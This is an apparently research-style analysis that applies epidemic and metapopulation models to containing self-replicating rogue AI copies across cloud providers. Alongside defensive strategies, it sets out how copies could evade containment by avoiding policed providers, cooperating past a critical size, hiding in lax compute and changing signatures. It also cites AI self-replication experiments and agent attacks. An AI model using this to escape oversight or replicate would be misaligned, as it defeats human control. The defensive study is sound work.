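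The effect is larger when γ is smaller. The Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani chapter considers networks with γ of about 2.5 in which hosts seldom have more than a few hundred or a thousand contacts. The threshold in these networks is about a tenth of that in an even network with the same average number of contacts. This reduction matters more to a defender than whether the threshold ever reaches zero, because someone who knows only the average will be much too optimistic.

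The formula also treats all hosts with the same number of contacts as interchangeable. This is accurate if contacts change much faster than the infection spreads, but in many networks they change slowly, so it matters which hosts are linked. Some researchers therefore prefer an approximation that uses the full map of links. It gives a threshold of 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for every linked pair of hosts and a 0 for every other pair). On a power-law network, Λ is roughly the larger of E[k²]/E[k] and the square root of the largest number of contacts any host has.

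The two approximations agree when γ is below 2.5. Above that, the one that keeps the map gives a lower threshold. When γ is above 3, the simpler one's threshold stays above zero however large the network is, while the other's falls to zero as the network grows. The approximations differ because a large hub can keep reinfecting its neighbours as they recover, and they can reinfect the hub when it recovers.

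Some physicists argued that this didn't amount to an epidemic, because the infection would stay around the biggest hubs and reach a negligible share of the network. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues think a 2013 proof by Mountford and colleagues rules this out. The proof shows that on a power-law network, for any spreading rate above zero, the time an infection takes to die out grows exponentially with the number of hosts. Large simulations also support the lower threshold. So the dispute gives no reason to think the simple formula exaggerates the danger of hubs, and for some networks the formula understates the danger.

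In the uneven network of 100,000 hosts, the two approximations give nearly the same answer because E[k²]/E[k] is about 257 and the square root of 505 is only about 22.

The argument also assumes that a machine can be infected again after it recovers. If the owner fixes the flaw when shutting down a copy, the machine can't catch the same infection twice. For a random network the threshold is then E[k]/(E[k²] − 2E[k]), which is still about 0.0039 for the uneven network. Hubs therefore remain dangerous in the early stages, but a hub that has recovered can't keep passing the infection back and forth with its neighbours. An infection like this always ends, though possibly after it has reached most of the network.

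### If every host can make only a few contacts

The most important limit is that a hub may not be able to try all its contacts quickly. In the original model, an infected hub tries all 505 of its contacts in the time an ordinary host takes to try five. Yang, Ren and colleagues pointed out in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* that this is often unrealistic. A person with hundreds of acquaintances can meet only a few of them in a week, and a salesman has to phone his customers one at a time.

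In their version, every infected host makes the same number of contact attempts, A, in each step of time, however many neighbours it has. A hub is still more likely to catch the infection, but it is no better than anyone else at passing it on. The total number of attempts depends only on how many hosts are infected, so if I is the infected share of the network, then early in an outbreak

dI/dt ≈ −I + λAI.

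The infection grows only if λA is greater than 1, so the threshold is 1/A and no longer depends on E[k²]. Yang and colleagues ran simulations on networks of 2,000 nodes with various kinds of hubs, and the threshold was the same in all of them. It also didn't fall as the network grew. If A is 10, the even and uneven networks in the example both have a threshold of 0.1.

The argument assumes that the infection can get from any part of the network to any other fairly easily. It wouldn't hold on a grid, for example, where each host can reach only its neighbors.

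A rogue AI could be limited in this way. In Palisade's experiment, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each new copy, and having a thousand vulnerable machines available wouldn't have made it faster. A hub with room for many copies doesn't have this limit, because each copy can make its own attempts. Whether a cloud provider is that kind of hub is a separate question.

### Protecting hosts at random

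Immunising a host means making it unable to catch the infection, for example by fixing the flaw that lets a copy in. The simplest way to do this is to choose hosts without regard to their contacts. If a share *g* of all hosts is immune, an infected host wastes that share of its attempts, which has the same effect as reducing λ to λ(1 − *g*). To stop the infection, defenders have to protect a share of at least

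1 − λc/λ.

If λ is 0.2, protecting half of the hosts at random is enough in the even network, where λc is 0.1, but the uneven network needs about 98%. If λ is only 0.1, the even network needs no protection, but the uneven one still needs about 96%. Random protection leaves too many hubs exposed. If defenders protect 90% of the hosts at random, the infection can still use 100 hubs.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this with simulations at λ = 0.25. In a network where all hosts had a similar number of contacts, the infection died out once about 38.5% of the hosts were immune. In a scale-free network, protecting more hosts at random made the infection rarer, but it survived at every level they tried if the network was large enough. On a real map of the internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a quarter of the nodes at random cut the number of infections by less than half.

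*Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks*, by Gómez-Gardeñes, Echenique and Moreno, cites the same work for the claim that defenders who choose nodes at random may have to protect as many as 80% of them. The formula gives a similar figure, about 81%, for a million nodes at λ = 0.25. That figure would be higher for a larger network or a smaller γ.

### Protecting the hubs first

Targeted immunisation protects hosts in order from most contacts to fewest. In the scale-free network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the infection disappeared when about 16% of the hosts were immune. Their approximate formula had predicted about 7%, so it is more reliable for the general pattern than for the exact number of hosts to protect. In the network without hubs, choosing the best-connected hosts was no better than choosing at random.

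The uneven network shows how this works. Protecting all 1,000 hubs takes only 1% of the hosts, but 50.5% of all links lead to a hub, and those links are now useless to the infection. An ordinary host has on average about 2.5 usable contacts left out of five. Some have more than others, and their ratio of E[k²] to E[k] is

5 × 0.495 + 0.505 = 2.98.

The threshold is therefore 1/2.98, or about 0.34. At λ = 0.1, R was nearly 26 before and is now about 0.3, so the infection dies out. A theorem that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues quote implies that this takes, on average, at most 25 times the length of an average infection here, or 250 days if infections last ten days. This limit holds however the hosts are connected, because no ordinary host has more than five contacts.

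Most of the benefit depends on finding nearly all of the hubs. By the simple formula, at λ = 0.1, defenders can miss about 27 of the 1,000 hubs and still stop the infection. The approximation that keeps the map of links gives a stricter limit. One missed hub would still have about 250 ordinary hosts as contacts, which puts the threshold at about 1/√250, or 0.063, below 0.1. The hub and its neighbours might then keep the infection going among themselves for a while, although it would have trouble spreading further.

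Protecting hubs also works when each host can make only a few contacts, even though hubs then don't affect the threshold. Yang and colleagues compared the strategies with A = 2 and λ = 0.8. They also tried proportional immunisation, in which hosts with more contacts are more likely to be protected.

| Simulation | Random | Proportional | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, similar hosts | 38.5% | not tested | about the same as random |
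| Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, network with hubs | about 80% for a million hosts (formula) | 19% (formula) | 16% |
| Yang and colleagues, random network | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues, network with hubs | 35% | 14% | 7% |

Random protection is much more effective in Yang and colleagues' network than in the original model, and it has to cover 35% of hosts whether or not there are hubs. Protecting the hubs first still takes only a fifth as many hosts, because an infected host picks one of its neighbours to try to infect, and that neighbour is often a hub. In a large scale-free network with γ = 3, the best-connected 7% of hosts have about a quarter of all the link ends, so making them immune causes a large share of infection attempts to fail.

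### Cleaning the hubs faster

Defenders may be unable to make a host immune and only able to find and remove the infection, after which the host can catch it again. Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* (2002), asked what happens if hubs get this treatment more often than other hosts. For rogue AI, this corresponds to a higher removal rate at the hubs.

They set the cure rate for a host with k contacts to δ₀k^α, where δ₀ is a constant and α measures how strongly the cures favour hubs. If α is 0, every infected host has the same chance of a cure. If α is 1, a host with 100 times as many contacts gets cured 100 times as fast. For a network with γ = 3, they found that

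λc = αm^(α−1),

where λ is now the infection rate divided by δ₀. The threshold is zero when α is 0, as before, but it is above zero for any α greater than 0. With *m* = 3, it is about 0.04 for α = 0.1, 0.29 for α = 0.5, and 1 for α = 1. This is good news for defenders who can only guess which hosts are hubs, because a policy that misses some hubs and mistakes ordinary hosts for hubs can still have a positive α.

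The uneven network shows roughly how large the effect is. We assume throughout that ordinary hosts take ten days on average to clear an infection, and we measure λ relative to that recovery rate.

| Average time to clean a hub | Threshold, λc |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.0039 |
| 1 day | 0.036 |
| 2.4 hours | 0.2 |

Cleaning hubs in one day instead of ten raises the threshold about ninefold. Cleaning them in 2.4 hours would make the network with hubs twice as hard to infect as the even network, in which every host has 10 contacts and takes ten days to recover. Defenders would treat the other 99% of hosts as before.

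Like the original calculation, this one has the weakness of treating all hosts with the same number of contacts alike, but it agreed well with Dezső and Barabási's simulations of 10,000 nodes. The claim that any bias towards hubs is enough is a result for γ = 3 and doesn't hold for every network. Networks with a smaller γ have larger hubs and need a stronger bias. If we repeat the calculation for an infinite network of this kind, the threshold is above zero only when α is greater than 3 − γ, so with γ = 2.5, α has to be above 0.5.

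Some of the improvement in their formula also comes from extra treatment, since δ₀ is the cure rate for a host with one contact and raising α speeds up cures for nearly every host. Dezső and Barabási measured the total treatment by counting the cures administered. At λ = 0.75, curing every host at the same rate took about 0.43 cures per host per time step. That number fell rapidly as α rose because, although each infected hub gets more treatment, there are far fewer infections to treat.

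### Finding hubs without a map

Treating hubs first requires knowing which hosts have the most contacts. On the internet nobody has a complete list, and a machine's owner may not know which other machines can reach it. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that doesn't need such a list, called acquaintance immunisation. Defenders pick a host at random, then protect one of its contacts, also chosen at random, instead of the host itself.

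This works because hubs are on many other hosts' lists. In the uneven network, 1% of hosts are hubs, but a random contact of a random host is a hub about half the time. By the simple formula, about 7,100 requests would be enough to stop an infection with λ = 0.1. They would protect about 970 hubs and 3,500 ordinary hosts, or between 4% and 5% of the network. That is more than the 1% that defenders with a complete map would need to protect, but far less than 96%.

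Cohen and colleagues analysed power-law networks and infections from which hosts recover with immunity. When γ is between 2 and 3, stopping the infection by protecting hosts at random requires protecting nearly all of them, while Cohen and colleagues' method requires protecting about 25%. These figures assume the hardest case, in which an infected host always infects every unprotected neighbour. The researchers also suggested protecting only hosts that at least two others have named, which reduces the number of hosts to protect but takes more requests.

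The method depends on honest answers, but only about other hosts. Cohen and colleagues thought this made it harder to manipulate than asking everyone how many contacts they have, since those who name a contact help protect themselves. The equivalent for machines would be to check which other machines a given one has logged in to, but an intruder who controls the machine could change those records.

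Acquaintance immunisation works better with a little more information. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) describes protecting the contact only if it meets a further condition, such as having more than a certain number of links. Its simulations on social networks and an artificial scale-free network suggest that this is the most efficient of the local strategies it compares. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues have each node find and protect the best-connected node within a certain distance. On two maps of the internet, this did better than acquaintance immunisation and worse than protecting the best-connected nodes in the whole network, while random protection did worst.

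Their results also show that the number of contacts isn't the only thing that matters. Protecting the best-connected nodes was less effective on the map of individual routers than on the other map, where the hubs were spread out. The router map's hubs tended to be linked to one another, so several protected nodes were protecting the same part of the network. Other researchers have found that an infection starting at a hub on the edge of a network may reach all of the hub's neighbours and stop there, while one starting at a host with fewer contacts in a densely linked centre spreads much further. Removing one such central host may not help much, since the infection can spread by many other routes. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues concluded that no single measure reliably identifies the most dangerous hosts on every network.

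## Is a cloud provider a hub, and what does policing it do to the spread?

In network theory a hub is a single machine with many contacts, whereas a cloud provider owns many machines, most with an ordinary number of contacts, so most results about hubs don't apply to it. A provider is useful to defenders because it has authority over all its machines at once. In a simple model with illustrative numbers, strict policing of the providers that receive 71% of new copies cuts R from 4 to 1.3. That is not enough to stop the spread, and copies that learn to avoid those providers undo more than half of the reduction. Purging whole providers works well if there are only a few of them and no copies run anywhere else.

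### One machine or many

A hub is either infected or healthy, but a provider can have one infected machine among a million healthy ones. A copy running in a rented Amazon account can reach the same targets on the internet as a copy at a small neocloud, unless it has broken into Amazon's management systems.

If copies land on hosts at random, a provider with 100 times as many hosts as its competitor will receive about 100 times as many copies. Each of those copies starts new ones no faster than a copy anywhere else, so the larger provider accounts for about 100 times as much of the spread. In contrast, the danger from a hub grows with the square of its contacts, so a hub with 100 times as many contacts is about 10,000 times as dangerous.

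The network of contacts may not have hubs. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, compares four networks that malware uses. On the network of internet addresses, nearly every machine can contact every other, so all of them have about the same number of contacts and there are no hubs to target. On a company network where 382 machines shared administrator accounts, the machines fell into four groups by number of contacts, again without a long tail of hubs. The two email networks had something closer to hubs, but defenders would still have had to protect the best-connected 10% of users in a network of address books, and 87% in a network of people who had recently exchanged messages. An open market in rented accelerators looks most like the network of internet addresses, because any copy with money can reach any provider that sells to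 strangers.

So the low epidemic threshold doesn't apply here, and defenders can't expect to stop an infection by protecting 1% of hosts. They have to protect a large share of all hosts.

Concentrated ownership makes that coverage easy to achieve. Network theory measures the effort of protection by the number of nodes protected, so protecting 1,000 hubs takes 1,000 separate actions. But a provider can change a rule once and apply it to every machine it owns. Defenders also don't need a method like acquaintance immunisation to find the largest providers, because they are already well known.

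### What slow copying changes

Epidemiologists have a separate theory for places that hold many individuals, such as cities, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues review what it implies for infections that individuals can catch more than once. If each individual has a limited number of contacts, the infection persists only when the infection rate exceeds the recovery rate, as in a single well-mixed population, and the uneven sizes of the places make no difference. If each individual can infect everyone else in the same place, a crowded place can sustain an infection that would die out in a quiet one. Researchers have used this second rule for malware on mobile phones. Under this rule, a large network with hubs always has a place crowded enough to sustain the infection, so there is no minimum infection rate below which it dies out.

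The rule with limited contacts fits a rogue AI better, because each new copy takes time to make however many vulnerable machines are within reach. Yang and colleagues showed that the network's shape doesn't affect the threshold under this rule, and Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, found the same for infections that leave their hosts immune. Targeting hubs still worked well in the simulations where hosts could be reinfected, but it helped much less in *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*, where infected hosts never recover.

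The squaring can come back in one case, when a single copy lands at a provider and multiplies until it fills every free machine there before anyone notices. A provider with 100 times as many machines is then 100 times as likely to receive a copy, and afterwards sends out 100 times as many, so it is a hub when treated as one node. This only happens if copying is fast compared with detection. If each copy starts a new one every five days and nobody removes any, one copy becomes about seven in ten days, whether the provider has a thousand machines or a million. At one new copy an hour, the copies would fill every free machine at any provider within a day.

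### A model with two kinds of owner

A better model for a slow-copying rogue AI leaves out the network and asks only where new copies land and how long they last there. Divide all hosts into sectors. Each copy starts new ones at a rate *b*. A share *p*ᵢ of the new copies lands in sector *i*, where the removal rate is *d*ᵢ, so that a copy there lasts 1/*d*ᵢ days on average. The reproduction number is then

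R = *b* × Σ *p*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ.

The sum is the average lifetime of a new copy across all sectors, and multiplying it by *b* gives the average number of copies it makes.

This example divides compute into a policed sector, owned by the five hyperscalers, and a lax sector. If new copies land in proportion to compute, the policed sector receives 71% of them and the lax sector 29%. The policed sector removes a copy after one day on average, and the lax sector after 20. As before, a copy starts a new one every five days, so *b* is 0.2. Apart from the 71%, these numbers are illustrative, and real removal times could be very different. The average life of a new copy is 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 20 = 6.51 days, so R is 0.2 × 6.51 = 1.30.

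The same answer comes out of a method that epidemiologists use when hosts differ, called the next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of new infections of one type that an infected host of another type causes before it recovers. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* applies the method to groups of AI agents that pass unsafe behaviour to one another. For the two sectors it gives:

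| | New copies in the policed sector | New copies in the lax sector |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in the policed sector starts | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| One copy in the lax sector starts | 2.84 | 1.16 |

R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population grows each generation once the share of copies in each sector has settled. When every copy chooses where to land in the same way, R is the sum of the two diagonal entries, 0.142 + 1.16 = 1.30. A copy in the lax sector leaves four successors on average. Nearly three of them land in the policed sector and die leaving almost no successors, but the remaining 1.16 are enough to replace the original copy.

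That is why further effort in the policed sector achieves little. Doubling its removal rate lowers R only from 1.30 to 1.23, and even removing copies there the instant they arrive leaves R at 1.16. Doubling the removal rate in the lax sector, which cuts a copy's average life there to ten days, lowers R to 0.72.

| Scenario (*b* = 0.2 a day) | R | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Copies last 20 days everywhere | 4.00 | doubles every 5 days |
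| 71% land where copies last 1 day | 1.30 | doubles every 40 days |
| 71% land where removal is instant | 1.16 | doubles every 87 days |
| As in the second row, but copies in the lax sector last 10 days | 0.72 | halves every 22 days |
| Only 30% land where copies last 1 day | 2.86 | doubles every 7 days |

Policing the large providers helps, because it cuts R from 4 to 1.30 and gives defenders weeks instead of days. Once it is in place, the population shrinks only if the average life of a copy in the lax sector falls below about 15 days.

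Containment doesn't require the lax sector to match the policed one, or to improve everywhere. If owners removed half of the copies landing there in five days, while the other half still lasted 20, the average would be 12.5 days and R would be about 0.87. That may encourage security specialists who see no hope of policing every university and small company.

### The vaccination rule

Instant removal has the same effect as a vaccine, so the formula for protecting hosts at random applies. Written in terms of R with nobody protected, it is the epidemiologists' vaccination rule:

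share to protect = 1 − 1/R.

For the network with hubs that Yang and colleagues simulated, where R was 1.6, the rule gives 37.5%, close to the 35% they observed.

In the two-sector model, R is 4 without any policing, so defenders need to cover 75% of landings to contain the spread. The hyperscalers account for only 71%, so R stays at 1.16 even with perfect policing. Perfect policing of 71% of landings would contain any rogue AI whose R would otherwise be below 1/0.29, or about 3.45.

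Whether a limit of 3.45 is high depends on how fast copies spread and how long they would last without policing. The limit corresponds to each copy making a new one every 5.8 days if copies would last 20 days, or every 2.9 days if they would last ten. Palisade's laboratory pace implies an R of 240, at which defenders would have to cover 99.6% of landings. No plausible degree of concentration achieves that, so containment depends on copies taking days to find each new host outside the laboratory.

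Slowing the copies down is therefore an alternative to covering more hosts. Balthrop and colleagues favoured throttling, which limits how many new connections a machine can make in a given time and doesn't depend on the shape of the network. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new web servers a second, while an ordinary machine contacts at most about one, so a limit of one a second would have slowed Nimda 400-fold without bothering legitimate users. Throttling works because of this difference in connection rates. A rogue AI that rents one more server every five days behaves much like a growing business, so a limit low enough to hold it back would also hold back paying customers.

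### When copies avoid the policed providers

The 71% figure is based on the assumption that copies land in proportion to who owns the compute. A rogue AI has strong reason to avoid the policed sector, and so would an operator who released one deliberately. If only 30% of new copies land in the policed sector, R rises to 2.86.

In this example R falls in a straight line as the policed share rises:

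R = 4 − 3.8*p*,

where *p* is the share landing in the policed sector. Each ten percentage points that copies shift elsewhere adds 0.38 to R. Containment needs *p* to be at least 79%, slightly more than the vaccination rule requires, because removal takes a day.

Balthrop and colleagues pointed out that the network a computer virus spreads over depends on how the virus looks for targets, so its writers can change the network to get round a defence. The Nimda worm picked internet addresses at random. A version that followed links between websites would have spread over a network of a very different shape. Defenders who protect particular places are therefore relying on attackers to keep targeting those places.

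Policing can select for copies that avoid it, even if the copies don't understand any of this. Suppose a copy passes on its habits along with its other notes, and two families of copies start out equally numerous. One sends 71% of its new copies to the policed sector and the other sends 30%. The first family grows by about 1.7% a day and the second by 9.8%, so after a month the second is about 11 times as large.

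The effect of avoidance also depends on which copies avoid the policed sector. Suppose copies in the policed sector still place new copies in the usual proportions, while copies in the lax sector place half of theirs in the lax sector instead of 29%. R must then be calculated from the full matrix rather than the sum of its diagonal, and it comes to 2.06. The long-lived copies in the lax sector produce most of the next generation, so where they place new copies matters far more than where the copies that last a day place theirs.

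The strongest reason to doubt the 2.86 is that it assumes *b* stays at 0.2. Hosts outside the large providers may be harder to find, more expensive to rent or too small for the model. If avoidance increases the time a copy takes to start another from 5 days to 11, R is back at 1.30 and avoidance has not helped the copies spread. Whether avoidance helps therefore depends on how much suitable compute the lax sector has and how easy it is to get.

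### When copies help one another

Both the formula and the vaccination rule treat copies as working alone, so that ten copies spread ten times as fast as one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, asked what happens if copies cooperate. They start from nearly the same model as the sector model. Each agent tries to add others, an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a successful attempt adds *κ* agents on average. A fraction *μ* of the population disappears in the time an attempt takes. The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*, regardless of its size. If an attempt takes a day and adds one copy when it works, and copies last 6.5 days on average, about 15% of attempts have to succeed for the population to grow.

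The model then lets agents pool their work on a shared attempt. It treats breaking into a system as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, in which each extra level of depth multiplies the work. More agents can search deeper, but with diminishing returns, so over a moderate range each doubling of the work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success. This produces a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who studied goldfish that survived longer in groups.

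Suppose that *b* is 0.2 when 100 copies cooperate and drops by 0.03 each time their number halves. With the sector model's average life of 6.51 days, if a purge leaves 50 copies, R is 1.1 and they recover. If it leaves 25, R is 0.9 and they die out without further action. The threshold is about 35 copies. Incomplete purges are therefore more effective than the simple model implies, provided they remove enough copies. But a defender who has seen ten copies die out can't conclude that a hundred would too.

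Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't give numbers for real systems. They assume that the fraction of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, although they note that a larger population may be easier to detect, which would work against the advantage of numbers. They also assume that compute and stolen credentials don't run out. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents shared discoveries on a message board. This is some evidence that such cooperation happens, but it doesn't show how steeply success rises with the number of agents.

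### Clearing a whole provider at once

The sector model removes copies one at a time, whereas a purge removes every copy at a provider at once. In 1969 Richard Levins published an ecological model of this kind of loss. It describes insect pests living in scattered fields, where a field's whole population sometimes dies out and insects from other fields later recolonise it. He called this a population of populations, or metapopulation, and tracked the number of occupied fields, not the number of insects.

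Here each provider is a field, or patch. Let *P* be the share of providers that have at least one copy, *e* the rate at which an infected provider carries out a purge, and *c* the rate at which it seeds others. Then

d*P*/d*t* = *cP*(1 − *P*) − *eP*.

If *c* is smaller than *e*, purges outpace the spread and *P* falls to zero. Otherwise *P* settles at 1 − *e*/*c*. For example, if an infected provider seeds two others on average before it is purged, *c*/*e* is 2 and half of the providers are infected at any time.

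In this equation the infection lasts forever, but that is only accurate for a very large number of providers. With five providers, half infected means two or three, and sooner or later those two or three will all happen to purge before any of them seeds another. When only one of the five is infected, there is a 38% chance that it purges before it next seeds another. With 50 providers, about 25 are infected, and it is extremely unlikely that all of them will be cleared while each is still seeding others.

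Andersson and Djehiche proved a formula for the average time to extinction, which Britton and Neal (2009), in *The time to extinction for an SIS-household-epidemic model*, restate. For *N* patches, with *a* = *c*/*e* greater than 1 and time measured in average purge intervals, it is approximately

√(2π/*N*) × *a*/(*a* − 1)² × e^(*N*(ln *a* − 1 + 1/*a*)),

where the e in the last factor is the base of natural logarithms. *N* appears in the exponent, so the time grows explosively with the number of providers. The formula is accurate only when *N* is large, but for small numbers the average can be calculated exactly. With *a* = 2 and every provider infected at the start:

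| Providers | Formula, in purge intervals | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 20 | 53 | 69 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 12,000 |

If each provider purges about once a month, five providers clear the infection in around five months, while fifty would need more than 900 years.

This is the best argument for concentration that the theory offers. The exponent depends on the number of independent decisions to purge, so putting the same machines under five owners instead of 50 changes it. Britton and Neal found a similar effect in households. When two people who live together infect each other almost at once, they are either both healthy or both ill, so a population of pairs behaves like one half the size. However, household members recover one at a time, so one who is still ill can reinfect the other. If transmission within the household is strong enough, the infection lasts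 much longer. A purge avoids this problem only if it removes every copy.

### What the purge model leaves out

An infected provider with more copies seeds more others before its purge, and two is a low number. If half of all new copies land at other providers and a purge comes every ten days, a provider needs only two copies to seed two others. With 100 copies, it would have to purge about every five hours to keep the number down to two. Concentration can't make up for slow purges. If each infected provider seeds ten others before its purge, an infection among five providers lasts about 170 purge intervals, compared with five if each seeds two.

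Some of those seeds will fail, because a copy that lands at a provider may be found before it has started another. If R within the provider is 2, the line of copies descended from a single arrival dies out half the time. With four separate arrivals, there would still be a 94% chance that at least one line survives.

Treating each provider as either infected or clean also has limits. *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model to time varying colonization and extinction rates (2025)* lists conditions for a classical metapopulation, including patches that can sustain themselves for several generations without newcomers and local extinctions that take many generations. With a new copy every five days, a monthly purge comes after only about six generations, so the fit is rough. A provider that finds copies within a day of their arrival doesn't fit at all, and the sector model describes it better.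 *Metapopulation dynamics on the brink of extinction (2011)* concludes that counting occupied patches is right only when each patch has room for many individuals and they multiply quickly. That may be true of a hyperscaler, but for a small neocloud with two copies, the model has to count the copies themselves.

The extinction formula also covers only the case where *a* is greater than 1. Andersson and Djehiche reproduced a separate formula for the opposite case, but *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic (2013)* points out that it is wrong. This matters little to defenders, because the infection is already dying out when each infected provider infects fewer than one other on average.

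The most important assumption is that purges are independent. If each provider decides for itself when to purge, one that has just cleaned its machines can be seeded again the next day by one that hasn't started. Ecologists call this rescue by dispersal. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* notes that linked populations can survive even when each would die out on its own, as long as good and bad conditions don't strike all the patches together. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate*, a study of a butterfly, explains that migrants are less likely to reverse local extinctions that happen at the same time. A defender therefore wants providers to purge together.

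Simultaneous purges change the result. Dezső and Barabási remarked that treating all infected nodes at the same time inevitably wipes out a virus, even when the cure gives no lasting protection. Five hyperscalers might do this by agreeing on an hour, sharing a description of what to look for, and blocking new accounts until everyone had finished. Success is more likely with fewer providers. If each provider has a 10% chance of missing a copy, five providers all succeed 59% of the time and 50 providers about once in 200 attempts. With a 1% chance of a miss, the figures are 95% and 61%. These figures assume that misses are independent. If all the providers search for the same signature and the copies have changed it, every provider will miss them.

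The model also has no hosts outside the patches. Suppose the five providers never seed one another, but copies running elsewhere put a new copy into each provider about once per purge interval. Then, on average, half of the providers are infected at any time for as long as the outside population lasts, and even a perfectly coordinated purge gives a pause of only about one interval. In the sector model, the lax sector has an R of 1.16 by itself, so it could keep reseeding the hyperscalers indefinitely.

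Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring self-replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware, where they think containment will be much harder. Each step in that direction moves hosts out of the patches, so a purge can't reach them.

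## How much usable compute lies outside the largest owners?

Everyone other than the five hyperscalers owned about 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough to run about 36,000 copies of a very large model or several million copies of a small one. Paying customers already use most of this hardware, so a rogue AI could probably get only a small part of it. The total excludes gaming cards, which can run small models but aren't tracked by anyone. Neoclouds own much of the compute outside the hyperscalers, and recent tests found serious security flaws at some of them. Mergers among neoclouds would probably do little to shrink the 29%.

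### Where the 71% comes from

Few companies publish how many accelerators they own, so researchers estimate the numbers from sales. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier version of its estimate showed a rise from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. The two versions differ by about three points for the start of 2024, so a change of a point or two means little.

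Epoch AI's method starts with Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the five hyperscalers, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The biggest buyers seem to pay 5–10% less per server, so Epoch AI credits them with 3–6% more chips than their spending implies. On this estimate, the five own about 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Epoch AI counts each company as the owner of all the chips it designs.

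Some of the evidence is thin. The split of AMD's chips among customers comes mostly from one research firm's figures for 2024, and there is little evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025.

Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, and its September estimates of who uses AI compute, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also stop at December 2025. The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising since then. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its data-centre growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs, which it will own instead of renting. Epoch AI estimates that the order's planned deliveries for 2026 total about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the world's total AI compute triples in 2026, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's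 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), those chips would shift a little over 2% of it out of the hyperscalers' ownership.

### Owning, using and controlling

The 71% measures who owns compute, not who uses it. Epoch AI counts the chips that CoreWeave rents to OpenAI as CoreWeave's. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, who may therefore be using machines that Microsoft doesn't own. Outside investors own part of some data centres. The data also don't show which country a chip is in, which matters if a government has to order a shutdown.

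Five AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates: OpenAI 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's xAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but they run their own software on it, so they may notice a strange process on a rented machine before its owner does.

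A rogue AI couldn't rent all of the hyperscalers' compute either. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents but has no cloud business, and uses them to choose what people see on its apps and to train and run its own models. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, and some of that runs Google's own models for business customers. Google uses the other half internally.

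Subtracting Meta's compute and half of Google's leaves the five hyperscalers with about 9.4 million of their 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting xAI's and Tesla's compute leaves the other owners with about 5.1 million. The hyperscalers then hold about 65% of the compute that could be for rent, and less if we also subtract what Microsoft and Amazon use themselves. In the two-sector model from the last section, lowering the hyperscalers' share of landings from 71% to 65% raises R from 1.30 to 1.53. Meta's machines still count for copies that break in instead of renting, and a large security team watches those machines.

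### Counting what is left

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. The 29% outside the hyperscalers was therefore about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. One copy of the very large model described earlier needs about 160 H100s.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Very large copies that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 5,300 |
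| xAI | 550,000 | 3,400 |
| Chinese companies (Nvidia chips sold officially) | 400,000 | 2,500 |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 750 |
| Everyone else | about 3.9 million | 24,000 |
| All owners outside the five | about 5.8 million | 36,000 |

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of "everyone else". It thinks neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Many others belong to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for projects that national governments promote and companies usually own. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. The group also includes Huawei's customers in China and American national laboratories that bought AMD chips.

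The figure of 36,000 copies is a rough upper limit, because not all the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI puts the working total at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. If the 29% also applies to working chips, there would be room for about 29,000 or 22,000 copies, respectively. The figure is also rough because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, while the number of chips a very large model needs depends on memory, and chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed.

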